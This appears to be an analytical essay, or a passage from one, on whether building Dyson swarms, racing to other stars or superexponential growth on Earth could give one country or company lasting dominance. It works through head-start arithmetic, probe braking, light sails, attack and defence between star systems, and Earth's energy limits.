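Mining asteroids would avoid much of the heat problem, since they are small and spread out, and material is easier to lift from them than from Mercury. Sunlight in the asteroid belt is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, but the owner could build the collectors there and move them inwards. The whole belt contains about 2.4 × 10^21 kg, less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. Spreading half of it over the same sphere would give collectors weighing about 28 grams per square metre, as much as iron foil less than four thousandths of a millimetre thick. This is not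 obviously too thin, since Armstrong and Sandberg's design already uses a thinner film stretched over stiffer struts. One of the pair later wrote that the largest asteroids would provide enough material for light foil collectors, so Mercury would not have to be dismantled.

The calculation also leaves out most of the industry needed to build the collectors. Stone, who treats the Solar System as the second of three stages of competition, objects that it ignores the work of refining material and building infrastructure. The objection is only partly fair on refining, because the calculation sets aside nine tenths of the power for processing and losses. But the factories, mines and launchers have to multiply as fast as the collectors, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that they do. A shortage of one input could hold up everything else. Stone suggests that this input might be a rare material for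 onboard computers, or the argon that some spacecraft engines use as propellant.

### Estimates from 4 to 60 years

Stone expects that an actor that tried hard would take between 20 and 60 years to complete a swarm. When a commenter asked where the range came from, he replied that it was his subjective opinion. He had rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's model with asteroids, closer orbits, refining costs and different construction times. He had not published the results, partly because he was unsure whether it was safe to show that swarms are easier to build than people think, so nobody else can check the range.

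The commenter thought it could be much quicker. A colony of 10^9 kg would have to grow by about 14 orders of magnitude to match the mass of Mercury, which is 46 or 47 doublings. At one doubling a month, this takes just under four years. The commenter acknowledged that this estimate does not account for heat. It also assumes a million tonnes of working equipment already in space. Starting with a thousandth of that would add only ten months if the smaller colony could double as quickly.

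Stone agreed that five years per collector is far too long for industry after AGI, and guessed that days or weeks might be enough. At that speed, 55 doublings would take a few years at most, yet his lower limit is 20 years. Some other bottleneck would have to account for the difference, and he has not established what it is.

Evidence from Earth doesn't narrow the range much. Binder estimated that a fully automated economy using existing production methods would double about once a year, at which rate 55 doublings would take about 55 years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, assuming machines close to the limits of physics.

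Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to build. It proposes choosing a technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimating how long the work would take. The one public example it gives is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plentiful robot labour could double in weeks. Nobody seems to have made such an estimate for a Dyson swarm.

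Other designs offer little help. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* proposes building 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74% to 2.77% of the Sun's output. If that is a share of the Sun's total output, each satellite near Mars would need a collecting surface larger than France.

### What a head start buys

On Earth, a follower that the leader left alone could eventually reach its own limits to growth and catch up. In the Solar System, both would draw on the same stock of material and the same sunlight. If they grow at the same rate until it runs out, the leader keeps whatever advantage it has at that moment. With r times as many collectors as its rival, it ends up with a share of

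r / (1 + r)

A ratio r of 5:1 gives the leader 83% of the total, and a ratio of 80:1 gives it about 99%. If both start with equal stakes, r is 2^(L/d), where L is the head start and d is the doubling time. The table gives the leader's final share.

| Head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 60% | 65% | 99% |
| 1 year | 67% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
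| 4 years | 94% | 98% | Practically all |

If the leader in space were seven months ahead, the same as the American lead over China in AI models, the follower would get about a third of the Sun's energy at Armstrong and Sandberg's pace. With monthly doublings, it would get less than 1%.

Stone calculates that an actor's collector area would grow about 80-fold in four years and about 150-fold in five. If a company or country began with $500 million and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend 80 times as much, or $40 billion, to match it. Stone also compares two growing swarms near the end of construction, after about 36 years, and finds that the first mover has about five times as much energy.

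The 80-fold figure measures what the second mover must spend to catch up immediately, while the fivefold figure is the gap that remains if it never catches up. A second mover that spent another $500 million after four years would stay 80 times smaller and end up with about 1% of the total. If it spent $8 billion, it would be five times smaller and end up with a sixth. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months, and at that rate a fivefold gap corresponds to a head start of about 18 months.

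A large state could afford $40 billion. Stone's stronger point is that the rival might not be able to build and launch so much equipment in time, while the cost of catching up kept doubling. After ten years at the same rate, that cost would be about $28 trillion, more than a quarter of annual world output.

More generally, a follower can make up a delay of

d × log2(n)

by investing n times as much as the leader did. If collectors double every eight months, spending ten times as much makes up for a delay of about two years and three months. If they double every month, it makes up for little more than three months. So a rich latecomer can buy its way back into a slow contest, but in a fast one almost everything depends on when each side starts.

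This argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal growth rates. Over 55 doublings, a slightly better design could matter more than starting first. If the follower learned from the leader's mistakes and its doubling time were 10% shorter, it would catch up after ten times the original head start. A three-year lead would disappear after thirty years, which is before the material runs out on Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable.

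An actor could dominate Earth with far less than a complete swarm. Stone writes that 0.1% of one would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth. That figure is wrong whether Earth's energy means the sunlight that reaches it or the power that humanity uses. One thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^23 watts, which is about two million times that sunlight and 19 billion times humanity's power use. Stone's conclusion still holds, because either multiple is overwhelming. He is also right that 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to a full one, since only ten of the 55 doublings remain.

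### Sixty per cent or nearly everything

In his essay for Forethought on outgrowing the world, Davidson asks whether a country could capture more than 99% of the Solar System's energy without already producing more than 99% of world output. A country with 60% of world output might only be able to claim 60% of the new resources. Other countries would have good reason to claim their own share, because a country with nearly all the resources could dominate everyone else. Davidson also considers it plausible that some winner-takes-all effect in space would give nearly everything to whoever is slightly ahead, and he leaves the question open.

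The simplest reason to expect a decisive strategic advantage here is first possession. The best asteroids are easy to reach and rich in useful materials, and whoever is already mining them is hard to displace, though the law may not recognise their claim. In Stone's scenario, asteroid mining becomes an ordinary industry with one or two dominant companies. One company starts using its own materials to make solar panels, and its claims and existing equipment put it about five years ahead of everyone else. At the growth rate behind Stone's $40 billion figure, a rival that invested the same amount five years later would be left with less than 1%.

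This route is open to much smaller actors than the one Davidson described, superexponential growth on Earth, which requires a country or bloc to have more than half of world output. A company or a fairly small state could afford $500 million. The initial investment is so small compared with national economies that relative output is a poor guide to who will invest more. A country with 40% of world output could outspend one with 60% if it took the Solar System more seriously. This undermines the expectation that the Solar System would be divided in proportion to output, though not always to the leader's benefit.

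An early start would be worth more if nobody noticed it. Stone points out that collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible to telescopes on Earth when seen edge-on. An actor could also work on asteroids on the far side of the Sun, or admit to making collectors and say they powered a mine. Stone is only about 20% sure that anyone could hide the work, and doubts that they could hide it for long. But a few years might be enough, since that would give them the 80-fold advantage.

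Secrecy would be most valuable at the beginning, but it would also be hardest then because the technology does not exist yet. Another commenter compared today's researchers with a medieval blacksmith looking at a modern battery factory, and thought that closing the gap quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. Others would also see the launches. A large mine gives off waste heat, which states worried about a swarm could detect by placing infrared telescopes where the Sun did not block their view.

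Stone also expects each side to build closer to the Sun, where its collectors can shade those further out, until they overheat. He thinks this suggests that the actor with the best design might end up with everything, which is plausible, but that actor need not be the one that started first. A sphere at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun has only about a fifteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance, so a latecomer could in principle enclose the Sun with much less material. Its collectors would have to work at about 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium. Shading could therefore either reward a head start or wipe it out, and the owner of the outer swarm would probably treat it as an attack.

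The commenter who proposed the four-year timetable had a different objection to the idea of a long head start. They argued that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that every faction with that technology would be racing to expand. None would choose to wait a year if they could lose everything by doing so. The commenter compared such a wait to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replied that an actor might still get ahead if it already had mines and factories in space, if the others were fighting for survival, or if it invested on a scale nobody else would consider.

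The objection is strong if rivals already have the technology, but it does not explain why they would all acquire it at the same time. SpaceX, for example, is years ahead of its nearest competitor in launch, and a state without a good launcher could understand that it needed to start and still be unable to. But a state that could not reach the asteroids might still be able to stop someone who could.

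The builder's government, people and launch sites would be on Earth, within range of every weapon its rivals already had. The swarm's first square kilometre of collectors would deliver about three gigawatts, the output of a few large nuclear reactors. The swarm would need about thirteen doublings, nearly a quarter of the total needed to complete it, to produce as much power as humanity uses now. Earth would have more energy than the swarm throughout that period, though Stone imagines the first mover eventually using lasers or missiles to destroy the second mover. The builder would be exposed for little more than a year if the collectors doubled every month, and for more than eight years if they doubled every eight months.

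Rivals might also have no safe way of letting the project finish. According to Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026), the physicist Ian Marius Peters calculated that a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140°C. He found that a partial swarm beyond Mars could capture about 4% of the Sun's energy and warm Earth by less than 3°C. This is a second-hand summary, but if the result is roughly right, anyone who planned to stay on Earth would have to treat a complete inner swarm as life-threatening. A builder that wanted to avoid war could build a much smaller swarm and still have more energy than it could use on Earth.

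The builder could also try to reassure everybody else. Davidson suggests the United States might be able to credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty while it took the resources of space. It isn't clear why those countries would believe the promise would hold once the United States was billions of times more powerful. AI might help make some promises binding, but even a country certain that this one would hold would be accepting permanent inferiority.

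A winner-takes-all result seems likely only if the doubling time is short compared with the time rivals need to respond. If doublings are monthly, a rival delayed by half a year loses nearly everything. If each doubling takes eight months or a year, rivals have several years to notice, invest and make threats, and heat or scarce materials may slow the leader before it finishes. Several powers are then more likely to divide the resources, though not necessarily equally.

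### Creating dominance and making it permanent

According to Davidson, taking the Solar System's resources could create dominance or preserve it. A country with 60% of world output could become dominant by taking 99% of the resources, but this requires a winner-takes-all effect. Preserving existing dominance requires only that each country take resources in proportion to its output.

His example of preservation is a country whose better technology has given it 90% of world output. Once technology reached its limits, other countries would copy it and close the gap. But if the country uses its temporary lead to take 90% of the Solar System's resources, the others can copy every machine it owns and still have only 10% of the energy and material to run them with.

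This makes the second argument much less demanding. It doesn't depend on secrecy or a special advantage from starting early, and it holds even if growth in space is slow, as long as the leader invests in proportion to its output and the others don't grow faster. It also explains why a temporary advantage on Earth could matter for so long. Under Davidson's hyperbolic equation, a leader with 60% of world output needs fewer than eight doublings to reach 99%, and Earth's sunlight allows about thirteen. A country could therefore outgrow the rest of the world before it needed to leave the planet, then use the Solar System to keep others from ever catching up.

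If nobody was dominant beforehand, a proportional division would instead lock in a balance of power. A country that started with a 60% share would keep 60%, and its rivals would share about 1.5 × 10^26 watts, which is trillions of times what humanity uses today and surely enough to make them hard to conquer.

Calling this "permanent" also assumes that the owners can keep what they take. Collectors wear out, and replacing them takes material that others may want. A coalition could attack the leader, its own population could divide the property differently, or a successor could give some of it away. But none of these would make the resources unclaimed again, so a country that missed the original division would have to take its share from someone already using it.

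Davidson estimates that a country that captured nearly all of the Solar System's energy and materials would hold more than 99.9% of all resources, counting those on Earth, and thinks it could plausibly go on to secure everything beyond the Solar System.

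## Reaching other stars first

A spacecraft travelling as fast as Voyager 2, one of the few to have left the Solar System, would take about 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. A power that wanted to claim other stars before its rivals would have to launch craft thousands of times faster, stop them at their destination and have them build an industry from local materials. Arriving first might give it an advantage that nobody could reverse, or only a few years before others arrived too.

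### Launching a craft and stopping it

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed dismantling Mercury to power launches of this kind. Each craft would carry a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other things from local material. They assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, partly because an acorn of about one gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using very conservative technology. Launching the heavier replicator at the same speed would take nearly 17 million times as much energy, in proportion to its mass.

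A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun or a bank of lasers, can do the accelerating, so the craft needs no fuel for that. But it has to bring its own means of stopping. If it brakes with a rocket, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

M = ((1 + b) / (1 − b))^(1/(2u))

Here b is the arrival speed and u measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel, both as fractions of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at about 0.57 for antimatter, 0.084 for fusion and 0.040 for fission. Because u is in the exponent, a moderate increase in speed can require an enormous increase in mass. The table shows how much a craft would have to weigh to bring a 30-gram replicator to a stop.

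| Arrival speed, share of light speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | More than Jupiter |

Nobody has built any of these rockets, and Armstrong and Sandberg count the rockets' efficiency among the weakest assumptions in the design. But they ignore magnetic sails, which could brake without fuel.

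If the launcher wastes half its power, launching the 20 kg fusion craft at half the speed of light would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about eight hours. Sending a 500-tonne replicator on the same journey would take about 15,000 years' worth, although a complete Dyson swarm could supply that energy in a fraction of a second. The size of the smallest workable replicator therefore largely determines who can compete to reach other stars first.

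Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it. Armstrong and Sandberg reach a similar figure for the galaxies: between half an hour and six hours of output for craft that carry 30-gram replicators and rockets to stop them. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launches would need between about 900 and 11,000 years of output.

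### Light sails

Light can propel a spacecraft without rockets. Breakthrough Starshot, a research initiative, proposed using lasers to accelerate a one-gram sail to 20% of the speed of light within minutes. The sail would reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in about 20 years. It would then fly straight through the system in a few hours, covering roughly the distance from Earth to the Moon every six seconds. The probe could send back pictures but could not establish a settlement.

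Heller and Hippke (2017), in *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri*, calculated how a sail could use the light and gravity of Alpha Centauri's stars to stop there. It would pass close to one of the two bright stars, then the other, losing speed at each before going on to their small companion, Proxima. The stars could stop a sail only if it arrived at no more than 4.6% of the speed of light. At that speed, it would take 95 years to reach the bright pair, and then another 46 to reach Proxima.

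*Optimized trajectories to the nearest stars using lightweight high-velocity photon sails* (Heller, Hippke and Kervella, 2017) describes a better path past the stars, which raises the limit to 5.7% and cuts the first part of the journey to 75 years. The sail measures 316 metres on each side, weighs 86 grams in total and carries one gram of equipment. At the same proportions, a 30-gram replicator would need a sail 1.7 km on each side. The paper also finds that a sail could stop at Sirius sooner than at Alpha Centauri, after 69 years. Sirius is about twice as far away, but it is bright enough to stop a sail arriving at 12.5% of the speed of light.

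With this method, the speed limit depends on the target star and on how light the sail is for its size. A more powerful launcher at home would not raise it. Two rivals with the same sails would therefore have the same top speed, and whichever launched first would stay ahead. But halving the sail's weight per square metre raises the limit by about 40% in the simplest case, where the craft comes to a full stop at a single star. The journey to Sirius would then take 49 years, so a rival with the lighter sail could leave almost 20 years later and still get there first.

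### When a later, faster probe wins

Suppose a leader launches a probe at speed v1, and L years later a rival launches a faster one at speed v2. The leader reaches a star at distance D after D/v1 years. The rival gets there after L + D/v2 years, counting from the leader's launch, so it arrives first if

D > L × v1 × v2 / (v2 − v1)

with speeds as fractions of the speed of light and distances in light-years. If the probes travel at 50% and 55% of the speed of light and the leader has a one-year head start, the rival overtakes it after 5.5 light-years. The leader wins Alpha Centauri, at about 4.3 light-years, but loses Sirius, at 8.6. At 90% and 91%, with a five-year head start, the rival overtakes after about 410 light-years.

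Even 410 light-years is a small distance in the Milky Way. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere of that radius contains roughly a million of the galaxy's about 250 billion stars. A rival that left five years late but travelled one percentage point faster could therefore reach more than 99.999% of the galaxy's stars first.

Nothing can travel faster than light, which limits how quickly a later rival can catch up. If the leader launches L years earlier and travels at a fraction v1 of the speed of light, no follower can overtake it within L × v1 / (1 − v1) light-years of the starting point.

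| Leader's speed, share of light speed | Safe distance, 1-year lead | Safe distance, 5-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 light-years | 1.25 light-years |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 |
| 99% | 99 | 495 |
| 99.9% | 999 | About 5,000 |

A head start therefore gives little advantage until speeds approach a common limit. If both sides travel at the same speed, the side that leaves L years earlier also reaches every star L years earlier, however distant.

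Anyone who expects faster probes soon has a reason to wait. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because a civilisation might keep postponing its departure for fear that later travellers would overtake the first ones and settle the destination before they arrived. He also found that waiting stops paying at some point. If the journey would take T years with today's technology and speeds double every h years, someone who waits t years arrives after a total of

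t + T / 2^(t/h)

years. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated h from 211 years of speed records, starting with a steam locomotive of 1804 and ending with Voyager 1. Top speeds doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, someone facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. Once a journey takes less than about 22 years, waiting no longer helps. For Alpha Centauri, after a correction for relativity, that point comes at 19.6% of the speed of light, almost exactly what Starshot proposed. Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate have dramatic effects on such predictions.

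AI could greatly change how fast attainable speeds grow. If they doubled every year instead of every 15, then by the same calculation a traveller to Alpha Centauri should wait until probes reached about 88% of the speed of light. Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, points out that a traveller who leaves at the best moment arrives before anyone who leaves earlier or later. So after an intelligence explosion, rivals with similar technology would have reason to wait and then leave at about the same time. But small probes are cheap enough that an actor could also send a few early ones in case nobody followed.

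### Dust as a speed limit

The practical limit may be well below the speed of light because of dust. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing one and a half billionths of a gram hits that hard. At half the speed of light, the grain would have to be about 39 times heavier. To expect one probe to arrive, the sender has to launch

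R = e^(dAρ)

of them, where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For probes with an area of one square centimetre travelling 13 billion light-years between galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, R is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40.

Dust is much denser inside a galaxy, and they do not calculate the losses there. If dangerous grains were a million times more common there than between galaxies, about one probe in 13 would survive a journey of 10,000 light-years at that speed. If the grains were ten million times more common, only one in 130 billion would. Past some speed, losses would rise so steeply that going faster made no sense, and rivals with similar probes would probably choose similar speeds. The head start would then matter again, unless one side had much better shielding.

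### Building before the rival arrives

A probe that has just arrived controls very little. A 30-gram replicator would have to double about 25 times to become a thousand tonnes of machinery. That would take two years if it doubled every month and 17 years if it doubled every eight months. Freitas's 500-tonne design needed 500 years to make one copy, largely because it collected fuel slowly. Stone, who describes three stages of competition ending with the race to other stars, guesses that an advanced civilisation would need about 20 years after arrival to build even a primitive swarm.

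The leader may not have that long. At distance D, it has the star to itself for

L − D × (1/v1 − 1/v2)

years. With speeds of 90% and 91% of the speed of light and a five-year head start, that is almost five years at Alpha Centauri and only 16 months at 300 light-years. If Stone's 20 years is about right, the rival would find an unfinished settlement at every star the leader had reached first. To hold a star, the leader needs a head start longer than its building time, which is much harder to get than a head start of a few months or years.

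Stone expects the attacker to have the advantage in fights between spacecraft. He also doubts that a first mover would have more than a few years' lead, which is probably too little time to surround itself with debris or build other elaborate defences. A newly reached system would therefore be far easier to take than a mature one, and the result would depend on how much each side had sent. Both the leader and the rival could send more probes to each star.

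### Attack and defence between star systems

Stone thinks the balance changes once a star system has its own swarm. He guesses that the defender would then need only a fifth of the energy the attacker spent, and perhaps only a twentieth. At a fifth, if one star system devoted its whole output to attacking another of the same size, the defender could hold out with 20% of its own output.

Distance is the main reason the defender probably has the advantage in a war between stars. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and it waits a century more to learn whether they worked. It has to send enough to overcome whatever defences the target might have built by then. The defender can respond as the attack happens, using energy and material from its own star. It can move its solar collectors out of the way, and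 replacing those it loses is probably cheaper than sending weapons between stars. Even if the attacker destroys everything in the system, it still has to occupy it, because the defender may have hidden spacecraft outside that can return and build new collectors from the wreckage. For similar reasons, a participant in an online debate about competition in space put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%.

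Dust would help the defender too. Grinding up an asteroid less than 50 km across would produce enough grains to put one in front of every square centimetre of a sphere as wide as Jupiter's orbit, each large enough to wreck Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes. The dust would weaken an attack but might not stop it, because an attacker could use armour and the fragments of a shattered projectile would keep going. Starlight would also gradually disperse the grains.

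The best counterargument is that an attacker could strike by surprise. A laser beam gives no warning, because no light from the attack can reach the defender before the beam does. A projectile launched from ten light-years away at 99% of the speed of light gives about five weeks' warning, and only if someone notices the light from its launch. Projectiles also don't need to brake, which makes them much easier to send than settlers. A one-kilogram object at that speed carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Anyone able to settle distant stars could therefore also bombard them. Stone accepts that an unprepared system could be destroyed without warning, so each system would have to maintain surveillance and a debris field for as long as it had possible enemies.

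The largest structures around a star might also be too big to dodge attacks. The participant who favoured defence considered this a major objection because owners might have to give up their most efficient designs. Unknown technology makes the defender's advantage less certain, especially if some weapon could set off a destructive chain reaction across a whole system. Forethought points out that castles and trench warfare favoured defenders only until new weapons removed the advantage.

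Stone's ratio also gives defenders less protection than it seems to. It compares two systems with similar stars, but an actor that owned more than five could in principle use them all against one neighbour and overpower it. At a ratio of 20 to one, it would need more than 20. The war would use up resources only once, and the attacker could then keep the star for billions of years. An actor with thousands of systems might therefore conquer isolated neighbours one by one, although systems far from the target could contribute little for centuries. Defence probably has the advantage between mature neighbours of similar size, but the evidence is informal reasoning about weapons nobody has built, and Stone's figures are his own guesses.

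### The first allocation of stars

William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought) that if star systems are easy to defend, the way people first divide them could last indefinitely. Owners might later sell some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. A "finders keepers" rule would let the groups that were most powerful when settlement began keep that power. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a more principled procedure could still preserve its designers' mistakes.

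The result could be permanent without any of these people intending it, because an owner that does not die, or that can choose its heirs, keeps what it has. However, MacAskill's argument requires defence to stay easier than attack, both while technology is still improving and once there is nothing left to invent, and it leaves open who benefits.

| | Defence is much easier | Attack is easier |
|---|---|---|
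| One actor settles nearly every star first | It keeps nearly everything | A later challenger could break its monopoly |
| Several actors settle different stars | They keep a lasting division | One of them could conquer the rest |

Strong defence therefore gives a decisive strategic advantage to an actor that has already settled nearly everywhere, and prevents anyone else from gaining one by conquest. Several actors seem more likely to set out for other stars than one, unless a single power already controls the Sun's energy or access to space. The launches need so little of that energy that having a large share of it saves almost no time. An actor with 1% of a complete Dyson swarm would need 25 days to make the launches, compared with six hours for an actor with the whole swarm.

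Fear of being left out would also push others to launch. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant power might send "police probes" to stars it had no wish to use, because it could not be sure of catching every group that tried to escape. Reaching those stars first would be the most reliable way to stop such groups. Rivals could reason the same way about the dominant power, and each would see the others' precautions as an attempt to take everything.

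A monopolist would also have to keep control of its own settlements. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is feasible because the owner could launch directly at distant targets and reach nearly every star within two or three generations of replicators, which leaves few occasions for goals to change. Stone expects values to drift apart over such distances. MacAskill imagines the first machines building radio telescopes to receive further instructions, but a settlement 1,000 light-years away would be acting on orders a thousand years old. If it stopped obeying, its defences against rivals would also protect it from its founder. A lasting monopoly would therefore need AI whose goals stayed the same for thousands of years without supervision.

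A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, doubted that the outcome would be settled. Immortal actors or AI institutions with conflicting values might fight until one wiped out another, and natural selection would continue among them. This is a good objection if attack is easy. If defence is much easier than attack, selection would mostly favour whoever claimed empty stars fastest, and it would weaken once none remained within reach.

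## Which arena is most likely to decide

An arena can be decisive in at least three senses. Someone might first become dominant there, or might use it to make permanent a dominance won elsewhere. The long-run future might also be settled there with nobody dominant, for instance if several powers divided the stars and could each defend their share. Anyone estimating how likely an arena is to be decisive needs to specify the sense, and it is unclear which one Stone's estimate uses.

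### Stone's 70% and 30%

Stone thinks the long-term future might be about 70% determined on Earth and 30% elsewhere in the Solar System, with a negligible share determined around other stars.

The figures fall partly because of the order. A later arena matters only if the earlier ones have left the contest open. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the chances that somebody wins on Earth, in the Solar System and among the stars, each on the condition that the contest gets that far. The chance that each arena produces the winner is then

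Earth: p1

Solar System: (1 − p1) × p2

Other stars: (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × p3

If somebody wins on Earth 70% of the time, only 30% of cases reach the Solar System. Every one of those cases would have to produce a winner there for the Solar System to decide 30% of all cases. If 1% of all cases were instead decided at other stars, the chance of a win in the Solar System once a case gets there (p2) would still have to be about 97%.

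Stone does not seem to believe anything so strong. He writes only that one actor could gain dominance over the Sun's energy, and he thinks people's ability to predict that competition is limited. He also spends much of the essay on what would go wrong if many independent powers spread through the galaxy, which he calls the default path. That future would almost never happen if one actor nearly always gained dominance over the Sun's energy.

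His word "determined" may cover outcomes in which nobody dominates the world, since the ways he lists for the contest to end on Earth include human extinction and everyone taking the advice of a benevolent superintelligence. If his 70% includes these, the chance that somebody dominates the world is below 70%. Alternatively, the 70% may be a share of only the cases in which somebody wins. The table compares the literal reading with two illustrative cases.

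| Chance of a winner in each arena, if reached | Earth | Solar System | Other stars | Nobody dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, then 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 40%, 30%, 5% | 40% | 18% | 2% | 40% |
| 10%, 30%, 5% | 10% | 27% | 3% | 60% |

In the middle row, somebody wins in about 60% of cases. Earth accounts for 67% of those wins, the Solar System for 30% and other stars for 3%, which is nearly the same as Stone's split. His figures are therefore compatible with a 40% chance that nobody ever dominates, provided they describe where a winner would emerge if there were one. This is the most sensible way to read them, though he does not say he intended it.

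Earth is the more likely arena under a wide range of assumptions. If p2 is 30%, the Solar System is more likely only when p1 is below 23%. Even if p2 were 100%, Earth would still be more likely whenever p1 was above 50%.

The chances also depend on each other, which is easy to overlook when using the formulas. Suppose that leads either compound, in which case the chance that somebody wins is 70% on Earth and 50% in the Solar System, or leak away, in which case it is 10% in both. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the average chances are 40% and 30%, as in the middle row. But if nobody has won on Earth, the probability that leads leak away rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a winner in the Solar System falls from 30% to 20%. The Solar System then produces the winner in 12% of all cases, rather than the 18% we would get by treating the chances as independent.

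The three contests might start at almost the same time. Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra's argument that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. If so, the contest on Earth would lose much of the advantage of coming first. Epoch AI doubts that extremely capable workers alone would be enough to develop such technologies.

### Whether Earth has enough room

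Davidson raised a different objection in a comment on Stone's essay, guessing that Earth alone has room for so many more orders of magnitude of growth that superexponential growth would produce a decisive strategic advantage without anyone going to space. In that case, it isn't clear that the Solar System adds much.

Energy gives a rough test of whether Earth has room for this growth. The sunlight that reaches Earth is roughly 9,000 times the power humanity uses. Under Davidson's equation, a leader that starts with 60% of world output has to grow about 200-fold to reach 99%, and one that starts with 51% has to grow about 2,400-fold. Both figures are below 9,000. World output grows less, about 119-fold and 1,240-fold respectively, because the leader starts with only part of it and the followers grow much more slowly. That leaves even more room if energy use rises in step with output.

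An economy could not use all of that sunlight, however, and other limits are much lower.

| Limit on Earth | Room for growth in energy use |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the planet | About 9,000-fold |
| Forethought's estimate for solar power on Earth | About 3,000-fold |
| Solar panels on all land | About 330-fold |
| Nuclear power, with as much extra heating as from doubled carbon dioxide | About 100-fold |

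The 3,000-fold estimate comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that panels on every piece of land would yield 6 × 10^15 watts, against 1.8 × 10^13 today. The 60:40 case fits within this limit, but the 51:49 case needs almost four times as much.

Even the 60:40 case would be difficult for a single country. If its energy use were proportional to its output, the leader alone would need panels on about 35% of the world's land, and the United States has about 6%. It could buy or lease land abroad, but then the countries it was outgrowing would control its power supply. It could also build at sea. Materials would be a problem too. A 119-fold expansion would take about 1.9 billion tonnes of copper by the figures in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, more than the 1.5 billion tonnes in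 known resources, though other metals could replace some of it.

Nuclear power needs far less land, but all the energy it releases ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) treat this heat as inevitable and study how it limits the habitability of planets like Earth. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about four extra watts per square metre, enough for roughly 3°C of warming. Nuclear power would release that much heat at about 100 times today's energy use, which is slightly less than the 60:40 case requires. At the full 9,000-fold increase, the surface would reach the boiling point of water, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. Solar panels would add much less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but dark panels on bright desert would still add some.

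Output could also grow without using more energy. Forethought reports that chips could do about 200 times as much computation per joule within the current approach, and perhaps a few million times as much near the physical limit for ordinary computing. A leader whose output was mostly computation could therefore increase it about 200-fold on its present power supply. Heavy industry has much less room to improve, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy. Earth's limits would therefore hardly constrain a leader that wanted research, but would much sooner constrain one that wanted armies of robots.

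How sharply growth accelerates matters more than any of this. In Davidson's equation, the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. His earlier work with Rose Hadshar for Forethought suggests slower acceleration. They looked at how costs in various industries fell as production rose, and concluded that the number of robots would probably have to double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. For the economy as a whole, they cite about three doublings.

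Call this number m. If the leader starts r times as large as the follower and ends R times as large, the follower grows by a factor of

F = ((1 − R^(−1/m)) / (1 − r^(−1/m)))^m

and the leader by F × R/r. Setting m to one gives Davidson's equation again. The next table shows how much world output has to grow before the leader has 99% of it.

| Starting split | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 73:27 | 43-fold | About 600-fold |
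| 60:40 | 119-fold | About 9,500-fold |
| 51:49 | About 1,240-fold | About 10 million-fold |

With m = 3, a leader that started at 60% would reach 99% only when the world used slightly more power than all the sunlight reaching Earth. A leader that started at 51% would have no chance without enormous gains in efficiency. Requiring 99% may be too strict, though. If ten times the rest of the world's output were enough for domination, the leader that started at 60% would get there after about 335-fold growth at m = 3, which is close to the limit if solar panels covered all land.

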